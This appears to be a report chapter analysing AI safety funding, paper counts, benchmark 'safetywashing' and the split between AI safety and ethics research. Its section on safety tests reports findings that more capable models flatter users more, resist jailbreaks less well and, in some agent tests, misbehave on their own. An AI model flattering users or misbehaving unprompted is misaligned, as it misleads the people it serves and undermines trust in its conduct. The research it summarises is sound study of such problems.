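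## Grants and papers: where AI safety money and attention went

The British and American institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, but research on the subject kept growing. Safety papers made up 0.7% of all papers at three leading machine learning conferences in 2021, and 8.3% in 2026 at the two held by the middle of the year. Funding grew too, though often for different subjects from those the papers covered. It is hard to say how much of this growth was new work, because funders and researchers can relabel existing work.

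### Who paid for safety research

A public dataset released in July 2026 is an attempt to trace the whole field. It lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as grants, publications and the founding of organisations, and links them to 129 organisations and people. It includes 79 grants and programme budgets worth $764 million in total.

Open Philanthropy was for years the dominant funder of AI safety. Its spending on technical safety research rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $43.2 million in 2017 and peaked at $81.7 million in 2021. But $30 million of the 2017 total was a single grant to OpenAI for general support, so that year's increase is a poor measure of how much safety research was under way.

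Grants for AI governance, meaning work on the laws, policies and institutions that control AI, grew from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. This growth began before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and before the political speeches that followed. The total rose from $3.6 million in 2021 to $10.3 million in 2022, a faster rate of growth than in 2023. A comparison of only 2018 and 2023 also leaves out a five-year, $55 million grant that Open Philanthropy made in 2019 to found a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Funders were therefore paying for governance research well before most governments took up the subject.

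Funders' announcements also did not always match what they paid. The FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the owners of a cryptocurrency exchange, pledged about $160 million when it launched in 2022. The dataset lists only $18.7 million in AI safety grants from the fund before the exchange collapsed that November, after which some recipients had to return their money. The two figures are not fully comparable because the fund also supported other causes.

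According to the compiler, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but this depends heavily on the entry for the British institute. The dataset lists about $159 million for the institute, most of it the £100 million that ministers announced in 2023 mainly for infrastructure and procurement. Open Philanthropy and the next-largest philanthropic source, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, together gave about $88 million that year. Governments were probably ahead in 2023 only if the whole £100 million counts as money for safety.

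Over the full period, the philanthropic grants in the dataset total about $415 million and the government entries about $339 million. Some of the government entries are multi-year budgets, such as Canada's C$50 million over five years, so less of that money had reached researchers. Even so, governments became major funders quickly. Britain, Canada and Australia had no AI safety institutes at the start of 2023.

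In November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving and reorganised its grants into 13 funds that several donors can support. Until then most of its money had come from one foundation, Good Ventures. Neither name contains the word "safety", although the compiler treats the change as another sign that the word was disappearing. In the same year the organisation invited proposals for $40 million of technical safety research. The new structure could matter more than the name if it makes the field less dependent on one foundation.

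### Papers that grew without grants

Money and publications often grew at different times. The compiler calculated how many papers each subject would have produced at the field's average number of papers per grant dollar. Interpretability, which received $1 million in grants, produced about 37 times that number. Governance produced fewer papers than expected, as did scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily check.

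The grant figures understate spending on interpretability research because they leave out private money. Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay their own interpretability researchers, and the start-up Goodfire raised $50 million from investors. Classification can also inflate the figures, as it did for evaluations. The dataset has no grants for testing AI models before 2024 and then about $97 million, largely because the compiler assigned the entire budgets of government institutes to that subject.

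The paper counts depend on the keywords used to search titles and abstracts. The first search for interpretability papers picked up work from all over machine learning, and the count fell severalfold when the compiler removed the bare word "interpretability" from the search terms. The list of events also depends on how thoroughly the compiler searched each period. It contains 24 organisations founded in 2024 and seven founded in 2025, but the difference may partly be because the compiler found better records for 2024.

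A separate count avoids some of the problems with keywords by using a language model to classify papers as about AI safety or not, based on their titles and abstracts. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted at the conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. The table compares the results with two of the keyword counts from the July dataset, the first of which combines many safety terms and counts each paper once.

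| Year | Safety papers found by keyword | Safety share of conference papers | Papers on learning from human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | 0.7% | 25 |
| 2022 | 427 | 1.0% | 43 |
| 2023 | 890 | 1.5% | 275 |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 4.2% | 1,010 |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 6.1% | 1,777 |

Both methods show that growth sped up after 2022, with the conference share rising most steeply between 2023 and 2024. Researchers did much of the work for the 2024 papers in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared and the year governments held their first AI safety summit. The timing is therefore consistent with a response to the technology as well as to official language.

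Dedicated safety funders can explain only part of the growth. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the conferences had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the compilers could check had such a link. The compilers will have missed some links, but most of the new papers seem to have come from researchers outside the established safety groups.

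Those researchers may have taken up new questions or described their existing work differently. The language model classified abstracts, so an author's choice of words could affect the result. The largest safety subject in 2020–22 was adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop small, deliberate changes to an input from fooling a model. It had been an established part of machine learning for years. Applying the formula for relabelled papers would require a sample of papers classified by method.

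### A method that lost the safety label

In learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a model, and researchers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the first model to give answers that the second one rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of this method in 2017 as a way to teach a system goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down.

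Companies later found that the method turned a raw language model into a useful assistant, and it became a standard step in building chatbots. The number of papers on it and closely related techniques rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. The 2025 figure was nearly half the combined safety count, although the two counts overlap to an unknown extent. In the compiler's view, the method dropped out of discussions about safety because it had succeeded.

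An analyst who searched only for the word "safety" might therefore conclude that the field had abandoned one of its main projects. Counting every paper on human feedback would overstate the amount of safety research, because many researchers used the same method to build more helpful products. A fixed definition based on method is therefore not enough.

Some of the rise in the count reflects a growing family of methods, because the search included newer terms such as "direct preference optimisation", a simpler technique introduced in 2023. The count also does not show how many authors stopped describing this work as safety research. Finding out would require reading what they said about its purpose each year.

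### What companies and universities studied

Most of this research concerns models before their release. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six leading American universities in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. To avoid counting joint papers twice, they credited each institution with a share of the paper based on its number of authors.

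On this basis, the companies wrote 1,527 papers across all areas of generative AI and the universities wrote 3,578, but the companies received 60% of the citations. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. The companies' lead came mainly from research on alignment and testing. Strauss and colleagues concluded that only academics were still paying attention to ethics and bias.

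These figures may understate the companies' influence. The data left out the main version of an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations. Without that version, OpenAI's generative AI papers had 17,709 citations in total.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words about risks that arise once people use a product. About 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers matched.

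| Risk or setting | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |
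| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |

The companies published least on copyright, on commercial uses such as advertising and hiring, and on how models influence people's behaviour, though the universities published almost nothing on copyright either. Compared with their overall output, the companies' biggest gaps were in misinformation and medicine. They published more than their share on hallucinations, where a model states something false as if it were true. These errors make a product less useful, so a company has a commercial reason to study them.

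Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and on a concern with existential risk that treats the model itself as the source of danger. Either could produce this pattern, and their data cannot separate the two. A company might avoid publishing research on addictive chatbots because the findings could be used against it in a lawsuit, or because its researchers think that losing control of a future system matters more.

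The study also measures only what companies publish. Company staff can observe how millions of people use a product, and may investigate misinformation or medical errors without writing a paper. Outside researchers would still not have the results, which is the main complaint of Strauss and colleagues, who propose giving approved researchers access to records of how deployed systems behave.

### Safety tests that measured ability

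A paper can have "safety" in its title, use a recognised safety test and still contribute mainly to making models more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how often safety tests allow this. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in a model's general abilities as progress on safety.

The researchers first scored 26 chat models for general capability, using their results on 12 ordinary tests of skills such as mathematics and reasoning. The score was the weighted combination of results that differed most between models, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation in results. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated how closely the models' ranking matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% would mean that the more capable model always did better on the safety test, and −100% that it always did worse.

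The correlation was high for about half the safety benchmarks. It was 82% for a test of whether models recognise everyday moral considerations and 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of only 67.5% with one another. A company could therefore improve its results on either safety test by training a larger model, without doing any safety research.

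General progress made models look safer on some tests and more dangerous on others. More capable models were somewhat worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. They also flattered users more and knew much more that could help someone make biological weapons. On the biological weapons test, where a higher score means a safer model, the correlation between capability and score was −87.5%.

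Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons why capability research gets labelled as safety research. People assume that anything from a safety team is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and academics adapt their applications to what funders want. These explanations are plausible, but the study analysed test scores and has no data on motives. A test can also be relevant to safety even if its scores correlate highly with capability. If a more capable model gives fewer false answers about medicines, its users are safer. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that making models larger won't solve.

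Their models are now old, but newer work supports part of the finding. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and excluded eight benchmarks with unreliable or nearly uniform results. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to other tests of the same safety concept. More capable models tended to do worse on the tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour.

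The most practical example is BBQ, a test of bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model, so readers may mistake better reasoning for less prejudice.

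Desai and colleagues also found that a test's format could affect the results more than its subject. Benchmarks in which a language model grades written answers tended to give similar results, whatever they were supposed to measure. This weakens any claim that a model has become "safer" on average, because the average may depend on how researchers score the tests.

The evidence is less settled for AI agents, which take actions as well as answering questions. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examines a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Across 20 models, general knowledge had a correlation of 0.71 with overall accuracy, but only 0.16 with how often the models correctly recognised harmless behaviour. The second correlation was 0.85 among the first nine models, so a strong result from a few models may not hold when more are tested.

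*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of agent tests, describes preliminary evidence from several tests that more capable models are easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. If this holds up, companies will find it harder to present greater capability as greater safety on these tests than on the older ones. Counting papers by benchmark could then also mix research on growing dangers with research on problems that larger models are already solving.

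### From "ethical AI" to "AI safety"

Before "safety" became the usual word for responsible AI development, governments and companies often spoke of "ethics". *Expectations of artificial intelligence and the performativity of ethics* (Kerr, Barry and Kelleher, 2020) examined 41 documents published since 2011 by governments, consultancies, professional bodies and others, mainly in Britain, Ireland and the European Union. References to ethics multiplied from 2016, as whistleblowers and employees criticised how companies were using data and AI.

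Kerr and colleagues concluded that talk of ethical AI was "generically performative", MacKenzie's term for language that people adopt without changing what they do. None of the consultancy reports explained how to deal with a specific ethical problem. A 76-page manual that data scientists used to plan their projects mentioned ethics once, as a constraint on the use of data. But the manual dated from 2000, so it could not show whether people changed how they worked after 2016.

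The documents also show signs of a larger effect. Britain's Alan Turing Institute set up a data ethics research group in 2016, and the Ada Lovelace Institute received £5 million over five years to study the ethics of data and AI. These are changes in funding and staffing, not in how engineers build products. The spread of ethics language seems to have led to research about AI more readily than to changes in AI development. The ethics programme in genomics had a similar effect on its own field.

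Kerr and colleagues also asked 164 visitors to a 2017 AI exhibition in Dublin to rank ten ethical principles. The visitors put safety first, ahead of privacy and transparency. They were younger and better educated than the general public, so the result may not be typical, but it suggests that they did not see safety and ethics as rival causes.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly collaborate within their own communities. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted papers using lists of terms, such as "reward hacking" for safety, and used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. Of the 6,442 papers, 2,874 were on safety alone, 2,959 on ethics alone and 609 on both. They then mapped co-authorship and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within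 one community.

Some of their other results suggest a less severe division. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had a record that combined safety and ethics terms. The most connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the two communities, which Roytburg and Miller present as a sign that the links are fragile. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of that concentration therefore arises because a few people in any research network have many co-authors.

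The literatures on AI ethics and AI safety may also be growing more alike. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Ethics papers dealt more with discrimination and injustice, and safety papers with technical failures and catastrophic risks. Both covered transparency, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Over time the language of safety papers moved closer to that of ethics papers.

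This could mean that safety researchers have taken up more of the questions ethics researchers ask. It is also possible that only the vocabulary has changed, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more similar. They describe safety and ethics as competing for public attention and funding, but their data do not include budgets and so cannot show which field receives more money.

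### Whether safety displaced ethics

Critics argue that talk about future catastrophe diverts money, people and attention from harms that AI is already causing, especially to marginalised groups. Roytburg and Miller call this the "distraction argument". Strauss and colleagues' finding about bias research in companies fits the argument, as does the text of OpenAI's website, where mentions of safety rose steeply and ethics hardly appeared. Such diversion is most plausible inside a single organisation, where managers divide a fixed number of researchers and chips between projects.

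Defenders can reply that safety research grew without shrinking ethics research, because concern about catastrophe brought in resources that ethics research would not have received. Many early donors gave because they feared that advanced AI might cause a global disaster, and without that fear they might have spent the money on something unrelated to AI. Conference papers on safety increased from nine in 2019 to 744 in 2025, and most of the later ones had no known link to the field's main funders.

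The two government institutes do not fit the distraction argument well. Both had included bias or fairness under safety, and both dropped it around the time they removed "safety" from their names. Research on present harms had a place in government because the institutes defined safety broadly, and it lost that place when they narrowed their focus to security.

The case that AI safety displaced work on bias is weak for philanthropic money, because donors who care about one kind of risk do not necessarily have a fixed budget for AI. The case is stronger for companies but still unproven, since there are no figures for how many people worked on bias before and after safety became the main concern. Paper counts cannot settle the question either, because an extra thousand safety papers could come from researchers who gave up studying discrimination or from students who would otherwise have worked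 on faster chips.

Researchers' earlier publications could help distinguish these possibilities. If many new safety researchers had previously written about fairness, and few researchers had moved from safety to fairness, that would support the critics. If most came from general machine learning while the number of fairness researchers kept growing, the defenders would have the better case. The conference records needed for this comparison are public.
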